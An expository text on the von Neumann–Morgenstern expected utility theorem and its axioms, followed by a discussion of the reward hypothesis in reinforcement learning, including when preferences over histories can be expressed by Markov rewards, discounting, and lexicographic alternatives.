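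One can also compare the treatments directly. Moving from medication to surgery lowers the probability of partial recovery by 35 percentage points and raises that of full recovery by 30 and that of death by 5. That is six points of full recovery for each point of death, but her first answer shows that she requires nine. This required rate is the same whatever lottery she starts from, so the indifference curves are parallel straight lines in Levin's triangle, where each point is a lottery over three outcomes.

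### Uniqueness

Suppose the expectation of some other function v represents the same preferences. Since x ~ B(u(x)), both sides must have the same expected value under v:

v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1 − u(x))v(w) = (v(b) − v(w))u(x) + v(w).

So v = cu + d, where c = v(b) − v(w) and d = v(w). If b ≻ w, then c is positive. Conversely, replacing u with cu + d for any positive c changes every expected utility from U(p) to cU(p) + d, which leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. The function u is therefore unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning a change of zero and unit.

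Other increasing transformations of u keep the order of the outcomes but can change the order of the lotteries. Squaring the second patient's utilities lowers the value of partial recovery to 0.81. Surgery then scores 0.824 and medication about 0.81, which reverses the prediction. Squaring the expected utilities instead would keep the treatments in the right order, but the results would no longer be averages of numbers assigned to outcomes.

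A ratio of two utility differences is the same on every permitted scale, because d cancels in each difference and c cancels in the ratio. For the second patient, the step from partial to full recovery is one ninth of the step from death to partial recovery (0.1 against 0.9). On the scale 100u − 40, full recovery, partial recovery and death get 60, 50 and −40, so the steps are 10 and 90. The ratio is also reflected in her choices, since she is indifferent between partial recovery and a gamble in which the odds of death to full recovery are 1:9. Ratios of the utilities themselves have no such meaning, because they change with d.

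The theorem does not settle whether these ratios also measure how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose someone is indifferent between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, so that $40 lies halfway between nothing and $100 on her utility scale. Perhaps the first $40 would do her as much good as the next $60, or perhaps every dollar would do her equal good and she dislikes risk. The theorem yields the same u in both cases. For this reason, when *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the argument from the axioms to expected utility maximisation, it includes a separate premise that the function in the theorem is the agent's true utility function.

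### What each axiom contributes

For each axiom, there are preferences that violate it but satisfy the other three.

A doctor who ranks treatments only when they carry the same risk of death violates completeness. Among treatments with equal risk, she prefers a higher chance of full recovery, but she has no view on how much extra risk a better chance of recovery justifies. Her preferences are transitive, and they satisfy independence because mixing two treatments with the same third one keeps equal risks equal and unequal risks unequal. If p ≽ q ≽ r, all three carry the same risk of death, and some mixture of p and r is identical to q.

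Majority voting can violate transitivity while satisfying the other axioms. Suppose three relatives of a patient rank outcomes A, B and C in the cyclic pattern from the children's vote. Each assigns utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to their first, second and third choices and judges lotteries by expected utility. The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Its preferences are complete, and they satisfy independence because mixing the same third lottery into both options changes nobody's vote. To check the Archimedean axiom, suppose that p ≽ q ≽ r. For each relative, subtract the expected utility of q from that of αp + (1 − α)r. The median of the three differences is at most 0 when α = 0 and at least 0 when α = 1. It changes continuously, so it equals 0 for some α, at which the vote between the mixture and q is a tie.

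Someone who values certainty for its own sake may violate only independence. Suppose a patient scores each treatment as p(full)² + 0.9 p(partial)², where p(full) and p(partial) are the probabilities of full and partial recovery. Certain full recovery scores 1 and certain partial recovery scores 0.9, but an even chance of the two scores only 0.475. She therefore prefers full to partial recovery, yet prefers certain partial recovery to an even chance of full or partial recovery, which violates independence. Her preferences are complete and transitive because they follow numerical scores, and they satisfy the Archimedean axiom because the score changes continuously with α. Levin mentions models that use a non-linear function of each probability among the responses to experiments in which people violate independence.

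She might reply that peace of mind is part of the outcome. Partial recovery that she knew about in advance and partial recovery after an anxious wait would then be different outcomes, and her choices would no longer violate independence. But if she may always divide outcomes in this way, independence rules out no pattern of choices. Anyone who defends the axiom by redescribing outcomes therefore needs a rule for which differences make two outcomes distinct.

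The patient whose first priority is to minimise her risk of death violates only the Archimedean axiom, because she finds no gamble between full recovery and death exactly as good as partial recovery. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* describes the opposite attitude, in which someone prefers any chance of a long and happy life, however small, to a guaranteed lesser prize. Osborne and Rubinstein's pessimist, who judges a lottery by its worst possible outcome, violates both independence and the Archimedean axiom.

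### Mixture spaces and infinitely many outcomes

Herstein and Milnor showed in 1953 that the options need not be lotteries. The options need only form a mixture set, a set with an operation that combines any two members in any proportion and obeys three rules. Mixing x and y with all the weight on x gives x, the order in which x and y are listed doesn't matter, and mixing αx + (1 − α)y with y in proportions β and 1 − β gives αβx + (1 − αβ)y.

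As Qin and Shubik (2015) restate the result, Herstein and Milnor assume that preferences are complete and transitive and add two conditions on mixtures. First, if x and z are equally good, so are their half-and-half mixtures with any y. Second, for any x, y and z, the set of α at which αx + (1 − α)y is at least as good as z is closed (it contains its limit points), and so is the set at which the mixture is at most as good as z. These assumptions imply that there is a utility function U with U(αx + (1 − α)y) = αU(x) + (1 − α)U(y), unique up to a positive affine transformation. According to *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021), the closed-set condition is equivalent to the Archimedean axiom when the other axioms hold.

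Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, proves a version of the theorem with full independence, which makes the proof much easier, and shows how to avoid assuming that there is a best and a worst option. One picks any two options that are not equally good and gives the better one utility 1 and the other utility 0. An option outside this range gets its utility from a gamble that includes it. If $100 has utility 1, nothing has utility 0, and $100 for certain is as good as an even chance of $300 or nothing, then $300 has utility 2.

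Bundles of Cokes and Twinkies also form a mixture set if one allows fractions of each, so the theorem applies to them. But independence is much less plausible for bundles than for lotteries.

Amounts of money are an infinite set of outcomes, and lotteries over them form a mixture set. If each lottery has only finitely many possible results, every expected utility is a finite sum, so it is finite even for unbounded utility functions such as √x and log x on positive amounts. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023) points out that Herstein and Milnor's result relies on mixing and not on any notion of closeness between outcomes. The result therefore does not guarantee that u is continuous, and someone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms may value $1,000 far more than $999.99.

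If a lottery can have infinitely many possible results, the four axioms no longer guarantee an expected utility. Suppose a gambler values a lottery at its average payout in dollars, minus the probability that the payout comes from a continuous range. A random amount spread evenly between $1 and $2 is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 to her. Her valuation is linear in mixtures, so she satisfies all four axioms. But she prefers a certain $1 to a draw that always gives more than $1, and no utilities for amounts of money can reproduce that preference. Levin notes that the infinite case requires an extra axiom, which is that if a lottery p is certain to give an outcome from some set, and every outcome in the set is better than q, then p is better than q.

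Unbounded utility creates a different problem. The St Petersburg gamble gives an outcome of utility 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. A half chance of the gamble, with utility 0 otherwise, also has infinite expected utility. But the gamble is better than an outcome of utility 0, so independence requires the whole gamble to be better than a half chance of it. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses this example to show why infinite expectations conflict with the standard axioms. They also conflict with the Archimedean axiom, because any positive chance of the gamble has infinite expected utility, so no mixture of the gamble with an outcome of utility 0 has an expected utility of exactly 2.

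One solution is to require u to be bounded. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) credits Menger with seeing the need for this in 1934 and Arrow with proving in 1970 that any utility function meeting the conditions of the expected utility theorem must be bounded. Arrow's conclusion depends on including gambles like the St Petersburg one, because the unbounded function √x satisfies every axiom when lotteries have finitely many outcomes. The alternative is to exclude those gambles. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) gives axioms that are necessary and sufficient for preferences to follow expected utility, with every expectation finite, on a set of lotteries that may include some with infinitely many outcomes. These axioms allow u to be unbounded. Which solution is better depends on whether an agent must have preferences about every mathematically definable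 gamble.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

The vNM theorem assumes the probabilities are known, as they are for a fair coin. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has only her own opinion about the weather. Savage's 1954 theorem covers such cases by replacing lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. Going out without an umbrella, for example, assigns a miserable walk to rain and a comfortable one to dry weather. If preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, then there exist a probability function P on states and a utility function u on outcomes such that one act is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. P is unique, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

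The probabilities come from choices between bets. If someone would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, she presumably thinks heads is more likely. Savage's axioms require such comparisons to be consistent across prizes and events, and the states to be divisible finely enough to turn the comparisons into numerical probabilities. They also include the sure-thing principle, a counterpart of independence, under which the choice between two acts doesn't depend on states where both have the same outcome.

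Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including acts nobody could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that leads to a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains. Levin writes that Savage intended the theory for "small worlds", in which a person can imagine every possible state, and that economists routinely ignore this restriction.

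Anscombe and Aumann's 1963 theorem makes the derivation easier by combining known probabilities with uncertainty about which state will occur. Each act assigns a lottery with known probabilities to every state, and the theorem adds further assumptions to the vNM axioms. The known probabilities provide a scale for measuring a person's opinions. If someone is indifferent between getting a prize if a certain horse wins and getting it with a known probability of 0.3, her probability that the horse wins is 0.3.

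### Every function on outcomes satisfies the axioms

The other direction of the vNM theorem requires almost no assumptions. Let v be any real-valued function on a finite or infinite set of outcomes. For lotteries with finitely many possible results, let V(p) = Σ p(x)v(x), and define p ≽ q to mean V(p) ≥ V(q). Osborne and Rubinstein prove that such a relation satisfies independence and their form of the Archimedean axiom, and the following argument covers the forms of the axioms used here.

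Completeness and transitivity hold because real numbers are completely and transitively ordered. Independence holds because mixing p and q with the same r, each with weight α > 0, multiplies V(p) − V(q) by α and so preserves its sign. For the Archimedean axiom, suppose that V(p) ≥ V(q) ≥ V(r). If V(p) = V(r), all three lotteries are equally good and any α works. Otherwise, α = (V(q) − V(r))/(V(p) − V(r)) lies between 0 and 1, and mixing p with weight α and r with weight 1 − α gives a lottery of value V(q).

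The proof does not require v to be continuous, bounded or sensible. A patient who gives death a utility of 1 and full recovery a utility of 0 still satisfies the axioms. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, a person divides the outcomes into good and bad and cares only about the probability of getting a good one. Her preferences satisfy the axioms however she divides the outcomes, even if she tosses a coin for each one or uses a division that no algorithm could reproduce.

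## Existence proofs for sequences: when preferences reduce to a reward at each step

The vNM axioms let someone rank whole days, games or lives however she likes, provided that she ranks lotteries over them by expected utility. The designer of a reinforcement learning system has less freedom, because the system adds up rewards that arrive one step at a time. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that this restriction doesn't rule out any goals. According to his reward hypothesis, pursuing any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. John McCarthy had described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both were right, we could build AI by building a good enough reward maximiser.

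In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney work out which preferences the hypothesis is true of, rather than confirming or refuting it.

### Goals as preferences over histories

Here a goal is a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. The goal does not depend on the environment, which only limits the lotteries an agent can bring about. A policy is a rule for choosing each of the agent's actions, possibly at random, based on the history so far. In a given environment, a policy produces a lottery over histories of each length. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, its lottery at each length is at least as good as the other's.

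Rewards rank policies in a similar way. Each transition t has a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, which multiplies all later rewards. Three transitions in a row are worth r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). One policy is at least as good as another if, from some n onwards, its expected sum over the first n steps is always at least as high. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted sum, and a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode. A discount of 1 throughout covers undiscounted totals and also long-run averages, since a policy with a higher average eventually has a higher total and keeps it. The reward hypothesis holds for a goal if some r and γ rank the policies exactly as the goal does.

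Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it induces to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking. Abel and Ho add that judging policies by which one is eventually better is a natural choice but not the only one. This criterion can leave two policies unranked even when preferences over histories are complete. Without discounting, a policy that earns 1, −1, 1, −1, … has a running total that alternates between 1 and 0. A policy that earns 0.5 once and nothing afterwards is behind after every odd step and ahead after every even one, so neither policy stays ahead permanently.

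### A reward that needs the whole history

If preferences over histories satisfy the vNM axioms, they have a utility function u. Write h·t for the history h followed by the transition t, and define the reward for t as the resulting change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

When the rewards are added up over a whole history, the intermediate utilities cancel. For three transitions, the rewards are u(t₁) − u(ε), u(t₁t₂) − u(t₁) and u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(t₁t₂), where ε is the empty history. Their sum is u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(ε). So the vNM axioms alone are enough for the reward hypothesis to hold, if a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

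This is little more than a change of notation. If only two transitions are possible at each step, a table of rewards for the hundredth step needs an entry for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, which is more than 10³⁰ entries. The hypothesis becomes a substantial claim only if the rewards are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the latest transition.

### Temporal γ-indifference

The missing condition has to express the idea that the past can change how much the future matters but not what is good about it. Bowling and his coauthors first show how to say "by how much" using only preferences between lotteries. Suppose someone prefers A to B by γ times as much as she prefers C to D. In terms of utilities,

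u(A) − u(B) = γ(u(C) − u(D)), so u(A) + γu(D) = u(B) + γu(C).

Dividing by 1 + γ turns both sides into expected utilities. With k = 1/(1 + γ), the statement becomes

kA + (1 − k)D ~ kB + (1 − k)C,

which no longer mentions utilities. Now write t·A for the lottery that gives the transition t first and then a history drawn from A. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires her to prefer t·A to t·B by γ(t) times as much as she prefers A to B. For all lotteries A and B and every transition t,

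k(t·A) + (1 − k)B ~ k(t·B) + (1 − k)A, where k = 1/(1 + γ(t)).

Suppose t is ten minutes of adverts, and a fair coin decides which of two films she will see. The adverts will play before only one of the films. If γ(t) = 1, she does not care which one, even if she much prefers one film to the other, because she is equally likely to sit through the adverts either way. If the adverts spoil whatever follows, so that γ(t) is below 1, she would rather have them before the worse film.

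The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if they have an expected utility function with u(ε) = 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h. To prove that the axioms imply this, choose the vNM utility function with u(ε) = 0, which is possible because the zero of utility is arbitrary, and let r(t) be u(t). Apply the fifth axiom with h in place of A and the empty history in place of B:

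k(t·h) + (1 − k)ε ~ kt + (1 − k)h.

Both sides have the same expected utility, so ku(t·h) = kr(t) + (1 − k)u(h). Since (1 − k)/k = γ(t), dividing by k gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Applying this equation to each transition in turn gives the discounted sum of rewards.

For the converse, averaging the equation over the histories in a lottery A gives u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = r(t). Since r(t) does not depend on A, the left-hand side has the same value for any other lottery B. So u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A), and dividing by 1 + γ(t) gives the fifth axiom. The current version of the paper links to a formal proof of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

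Rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor. Unlike utilities, they have a fixed zero, because a positive reward means the transition on its own is better than nothing happening. Adding 1 to every reward would change the preferences by favouring longer histories.

### An example with two transitions

A planetary rover can take a photograph (P) or drill (D) at each step. Its designer values one drilling as much as four photographs. Drilling answers most of the mission's questions, so she cares half as much about later steps once the rover has drilled. Taking a photograph does not change how much she cares about later steps. Her preferences therefore correspond to r(P) = 1, γ(P) = 1, r(D) = 4 and γ(D) = 1/2.

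| History | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| P, then P | 1 + 1 × 1 | 2 |
| P, then D | 1 + 1 × 4 | 5 |
| D, then P | 4 + 1/2 × 1 | 4.5 |
| D, then D | 4 + 1/2 × 4 | 6 |

For drilling, k is 2/3. The axiom requires her to be indifferent between two lotteries. The first gives drilling followed by a photograph with probability 2/3, and nothing otherwise. The second gives drilling alone with probability 2/3 and a photograph alone with probability 1/3. Both have an expected utility of 3, since 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 and 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3.

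Suppose that a second hole would confirm the findings from the first, which raises the utility of drilling twice to 7 and leaves the rest of the table unchanged. After drilling, a photograph adds 0.5 instead of its usual 1, which requires γ(D) to be 1/2, but a second drilling adds 3 instead of 4, which requires γ(D) to be 3/4. Since γ(D) cannot have both values, no Markov reward represents her preferences, even though she still satisfies the vNM axioms. When a Markov reward does exist, it is very compact. In the original example, four numbers determine the utilities of all 1,024 ten-step histories.

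### Weaker and stronger conditions

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from memorylessness, a condition that is easier to judge than temporal γ-indifference. It requires that A ≽ B exactly when t·A ≽ t·B, so the ranking of possible futures never depends on what has already happened. Under memorylessness, u(A) and u(t·A) are both expected utility functions for the same preferences over A. By the uniqueness part of the vNM theorem, one is a positive affine transformation of the other, so u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t)u(A) for some positive m(t).

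The multiplier m(t) acts as a discount but can exceed 1. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* presents memorylessness as equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with any γ(t) of at least 0, but its proof assumes that γ(t) is positive, and the equivalence fails otherwise. If γ(t) = 0, all futures are equally good after t, even though they were not equally good before t.

The remaining conditions in the table make the utility function simpler still.

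| Condition added to the vNM axioms | Utility of t followed by h |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(final state) − φ(initial state) |

Additivity says that if two lotteries each have a branch that begins with the same history, replacing that beginning with another in both lotteries never changes which is better, even if their other branches differ. This removes the multiplier, as we can see from the trivial indifference ½h + ½ε ~ ½ε + ½h. By additivity, we can put t in front of the first branch on each side, which gives ½(t·h) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½h. So r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), and m(t) = 1 unless u(h) = 0 for every h that can follow t, in which case m(t) makes no difference.

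Path-obliviousness makes any two routes between the same two states equally good, so a route's utility is the value of a function φ at its end minus the value at its start. This suits chess, where only the final position matters, but not gymnastics.

These conditions derive from the first axioms for discounted utility over time, which Tjalling Koopmans published in 1960. He considered streams of consumption without uncertainty. His stationarity axiom requires that if two streams start with the same consumption, removing it and moving everything else forward by one period leaves their ranking unchanged. Memorylessness applies the same idea to lotteries. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh needed stronger axioms than earlier theories of additive utility because each step of a history must start in the state where the previous step ended. For example, a robot that ends one step in the kitchen must start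 the next one there. Consumption streams have no such constraint, since any amount of consumption can follow any other.

### Must the discount be fixed, or below 1?

Most reinforcement learning uses one fixed discount. The rover's designer cannot, because her preferences require γ(P) to be 1 and γ(D) to be 1/2. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that such preferences are not irrational. His seven axioms apply to pairs of a starting state and a policy. Four are versions of the vNM axioms. The other three require that policies that produce the same behaviour are equally good, that plans made before an action agree with preferences after it, and that the value of following a policy for n steps approaches the value of following it forever as n grows. He uses these axioms to derive a reward and a positive multiplier for each state and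 action.

In Pitis's main example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low path (utility 100), a middle path (utility 0) or a high path (utility 50). It can jump down but not climb back up. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the rewards that fit the utilities of the high path and four routes with jumps would give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Pitis proves that every fixed discount below 1 has this problem.

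Pitis also allows multipliers above 1, provided that distant steps eventually stop mattering. Meyer and Epstein ruled these out by assuming that utilities are bounded for every sequence of steps. If t has a multiplier of 2, repeating it ten times before two different futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by 1,024, and further repetition increases the difference without bound. Pitis replies that the sequence may be impossible. A chess player cannot open by moving the same pawn to e4 over and over, so she has no reason to have preferences about it. This reply works for a particular environment, but it is less convincing in the setting of Bowling and his coauthors, where preferences cover all histories, whether or not any environment could produce them.

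A fixed discount is enough if only the best policy matters. For any discount below 1, Pitis constructs a unique reward function that gives the correct optimal policy and all the correct optimal values, although it may rank worse policies in the wrong order. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a simpler construction for a desired policy that chooses one action in each state, with a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other. The reward hypothesis is therefore trivially true when the goal is a single policy of this kind. But a learning system spends much of its time following imperfect policies, so their order matters too.

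### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who uses rewards to tell a learner what she wants. The learner acts in a Markov decision process, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and its policy chooses one action for each state. The designer may specify a set of acceptable policies, an order on policies or an order on histories of a fixed length. For each kind of task, they found examples that no Markov reward can express.

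One of their cases involves an unreachable state. Bob starts in the left of two rooms, and Alice accepts only the policy of taking action 2 there and action 1 in the right room. Action 2 keeps him in the left room, so the action he would take in the right room has no effect. The acceptable policy and the one that takes action 2 in both rooms therefore produce identical histories, and no reward can separate them. Alice's preference violates the assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce. She might have a good reason for it, such as a worry that someone will carry Bob into the right room, but then her model of the environment should include that event. Once the event has a positive probability, rewards can distinguish the policies.

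In the other case, which is harder to dismiss, both actions always take Bob to the other room, and Alice wants him to take different actions in the two rooms. Policies 12 and 21 are acceptable, while 11 and 22 are not. Whether Bob tosses a coin to choose between 12 and 21 or between 11 and 22, he is equally likely to take either action at every step. A Markov reward depends only on the current room and action, so the expected sum of rewards is the same for both coin tosses. The acceptable policies therefore have the same average value as the unacceptable ones, so no Markov reward can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

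The drinker who likes variety has the same kind of preferences. She prefers coffee after tea and tea after coffee, but memorylessness requires the same ranking in both cases. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* traces the two-room case to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. The simple task of continuing in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, also violates the axiom. If the state is only Bob's position, a reward cannot depend on which way he was already going.

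Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although the authors warn that this trend may depend on the environments they used. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them. A designer who is unsure which of these environments her system will operate in may therefore be unable to express the task with a single reward function.

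### Constraints, risk and possibilities

Some goals violate the vNM axioms themselves. Suppose a courier firm wants the highest expected profit, subject to an average of at most one complaint a day. Driving fast brings a profit of 10 and 2 complaints, driving carefully brings a profit of 4 and 1 complaint, and staying closed brings no profit and no complaints. The firm prefers careful to fast driving, because fast driving breaks the limit. But a coin flip between driving fast and staying closed has an expected profit of 5 and one expected complaint, which is within the limit, while a coin flip between driving carefully and staying closed has an expected profit of only 2. The firm therefore prefers the coin flip with fast driving, and this reversal violates independence.

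It also violates the Archimedean axiom. The firm ranks careful driving above staying closed, and staying closed above fast driving. But any mixture of careful and fast driving with even the slightest chance of fast driving breaks the limit, so no mixture is exactly as good as staying closed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a similar example to show that constrained Markov decision processes can break both axioms.

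There is less agreement about which axiom risk-sensitive goals violate. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1, and scores each policy by its average total minus three times the variance. Always adding 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Adding whichever amount the agent did not receive always gives a total of 1, for the best possible score of 1. This optimal policy depends on the first amount, so no Markov reward can make it optimal if the state omits that amount. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* attributes this to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, instead name independence as the axiom that rules out risk-sensitive goals.

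Independence fails for the variance penalty. A certain total of 2 scores higher than a certain total of 1. If each is mixed equally with a certain total of 0, the scores become 1 − 3 × 1 = −2 and 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, so the order reverses. Adding the first amount to the state makes it possible to reward the optimal policy, but expected rewards cannot reproduce the full ranking, however detailed the state is.

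Other kinds of risk aversion are compatible with independence. Someone who values a total of G at √G dislikes risk but satisfies all the vNM axioms. She violates temporal γ-indifference, because the value of an extra dollar depends on how many she already has, and adding the running total to the state solves the problem. Someone who values the total at 1 − 2⁻ᴳ also dislikes risk, and she satisfies all five axioms if the amounts are never negative. If t adds an amount g, then

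1 − 2⁻⁽ᵍ⁺ᴳ⁾ = (1 − 2⁻ᵍ) + 2⁻ᵍ(1 − 2⁻ᴳ),

so r(t) is 1 − 2⁻ᵍ and γ(t) is 2⁻ᵍ. The axioms therefore restrict the form that risk aversion takes but do not prohibit it.

Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, prove that scalar Markov rewards cannot express certain tasks of three kinds: multi-objective, risk-averse and modal. Modal tasks concern what could happen as well as what does. For example, a designer may want a robot never to be anywhere it could not return from. If the robot walks along a corridor without checking the door behind it, its history is the same whether or not the door has locked, so this goal does not fit the assumption that preferences concern histories alone. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the designer may see more than the robot does, so the history she judges includes whether the door has locked.

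### Enlarging the state

A common reply to the counterexamples is that they leave something out of the state. In the two-room case, the state needs to add only Bob's previous action. A reward of 1 for each action that differs from the previous one is then Markov. On the grid, adding the direction of the first move is enough. A reward machine is a finite device that tracks certain past events and bases the reward on them. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares rewards with other ways of stating goals and shows that reward machines can express an ordering of policies in a two-state environment that Markov rewards cannot.

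*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses the same approach for goals that depend on the distribution of the total reward, adding a running record, called a stock, to the state. Abel and Ho give the example of keeping a total within a range. The designer can also store the memory herself. Bowling and his coauthors extend their theorem to a designer whose observations differ from the agent's and who sends it rewards she has already discounted. But the agent may then be unable to predict its rewards if it does not remember the relevant events.

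For preferences that satisfy the vNM axioms, enlarging the state always makes a Markov reward possible, because the state can include the entire history. The original observations may still be insufficient for such a reward, so the dispute becomes one about how much memory a goal requires. Pitis answers this by grouping histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences between policies from then on, and treating each group as a new state. There may be infinitely many groups even with finitely many original states and actions, and uncountably many if there are uncountably many actions.

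Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest memory for a broader class of preferences over a finite number of periods. He merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, if every future plan is as good after one as after the other, and if both conditions still hold after any further step they share. He proves that no coarser memory allows plans to be evaluated recursively, one period at a time. In his examples, the memory might be a person's wealth or a habit formed by past consumption. Without this reduction, the state grows every period, which makes planning increasingly difficult.

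Even the smallest sufficient memory can be very large. Suppose a tourist in a city with 50 museums values each museum only on her first visit. Histories that differ in whether she has seen a certain museum also differ in the value of going there next, so she cannot merge them. The enlarged state must therefore record which museums she has visited, which gives 2⁵⁰ possibilities for each place she might be. Her reward is easy to describe, but a learner that treated each of these states separately could never visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

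### Optimal policies without a reward function

Preferences that violate the vNM axioms cannot be reduced to a reward at each step, however much memory is added, but an agent may still be able to act on them. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) considers environments with finitely many observations, actions and steps, in which the next observation may depend on the entire history. In this paper, a policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, no other policy leads to a better lottery over complete histories.

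They prove that an optimal policy exists if preferences over the attainable lotteries are complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency is the half of independence that says if B is at least as good as A, then mixing both with the same C must leave B's mixture at least as good as A's, though a strict preference may turn into a tie. The proof can work backwards from the last step, starting with the best final action after each history. One step earlier, each action leads to a lottery over the results of those final choices. By consistency, improving what happens after one observation cannot make the whole lottery worse, so the best plans for later steps can be combined into a best plan for the whole period.

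Suppose a power company prefers any plan with no chance of a meltdown to any plan with some chance. It ranks safe plans by expected profit and unsafe ones only by the probability of a meltdown. These preferences are consistent but violate independence, because when two safe plans are each mixed with the same unsafe plan, their profits no longer affect the ranking. They also violate the Archimedean axiom. No reward function represents them, even if the reward can depend on the full history, yet the company still has an optimal policy.

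Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee that one policy is best at every point in time. Colaço Carr and his coauthors give roughly this example. A light will turn red or blue with equal probability, and a robot can then press a button. Pressing is good if every history in the lottery includes a red light, and bad otherwise. Before the light comes on, both colours are possible, so the best plan is never to press. Once it has turned red, the best plan is to press. No policy is best at both times, and the preferences violate consistency.

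An optimal policy may also need more memory than the agent has. If the agent can use only some feature of its history, such as the last few observations, it can act optimally only if one action is optimal after all histories of the same length that share that feature. This problem can arise whether or not the preferences have a reward function.

Colaço Carr and colleagues give another test for preferences that fit a Markov reward with fixed weights on each time step. Such preferences depend only on the time-weighted frequency of each feature-action pair, and satisfy the vNM axioms when treated as preferences over these frequencies. Alice's preferences in the two-room case fail this test because the two coin tosses lead to identical frequencies.

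### Do the axioms suit every goal?

Bowling and his coauthors discuss an automated taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Its reward function must imply an exact rate of trade-off between minutes of delay and risk of injury. A designer may have no view about this rate, or may think no single rate is correct. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan raise this as an objection to completeness. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses values that may not be comparable, such as justice and mercy, and points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

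The taxi's choices will imply some trade-off in any case, but its designer need not consider it correct. If she writes a reward function anyway, some of its numbers will reflect her goals and others will only fill gaps in them, and nobody can tell which are which by looking at the function. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want designers to know which conditions a reward function imposes and to remain open to other ways of stating goals, but they do not recommend abandoning rewards.

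The alternatives to Markov rewards are also limited in what they can express. Linear temporal logic describes goals by formulas such as "eventually reach the exit and never touch the wall". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* shows that it can express some orderings of policies that Markov rewards cannot, and vice versa. Long-run average reward cannot distinguish policies that differ only in an action taken once at the start, although both Markov rewards and temporal logic can. One can also keep temporal γ-indifference and give up the Archimedean axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that each transition then has a list of rewards in order of priority instead of a single number.

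## What replaces a single number when an axiom is given up

The patient who minimises her risk of death before considering anything else violates only the Archimedean axiom. The doctor who compares treatments only when they carry the same risk of death violates only completeness, and the relatives whose votes form a cycle violate only transitivity. No expected utility represents any of these preferences, but the patient's can be represented by a list of numbers compared in order of priority, the doctor's by a set of utility functions that must all agree, and the relatives' by a score for each pair of options.

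### Without the Archimedean axiom: numbers in order of priority

In 1954 Melvin Hausner extended the vNM theorem to preferences that may violate the Archimedean axiom. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, preferences satisfy the other three axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a list of numbers such that the person ranks lotteries by their average lists, compared lexicographically. The cautious patient can assign (−1, 0) to death, (0, 0) to partial recovery and (0, 1) to full recovery. A treatment's first average is then minus its probability of death, and its second is its probability of full recovery.

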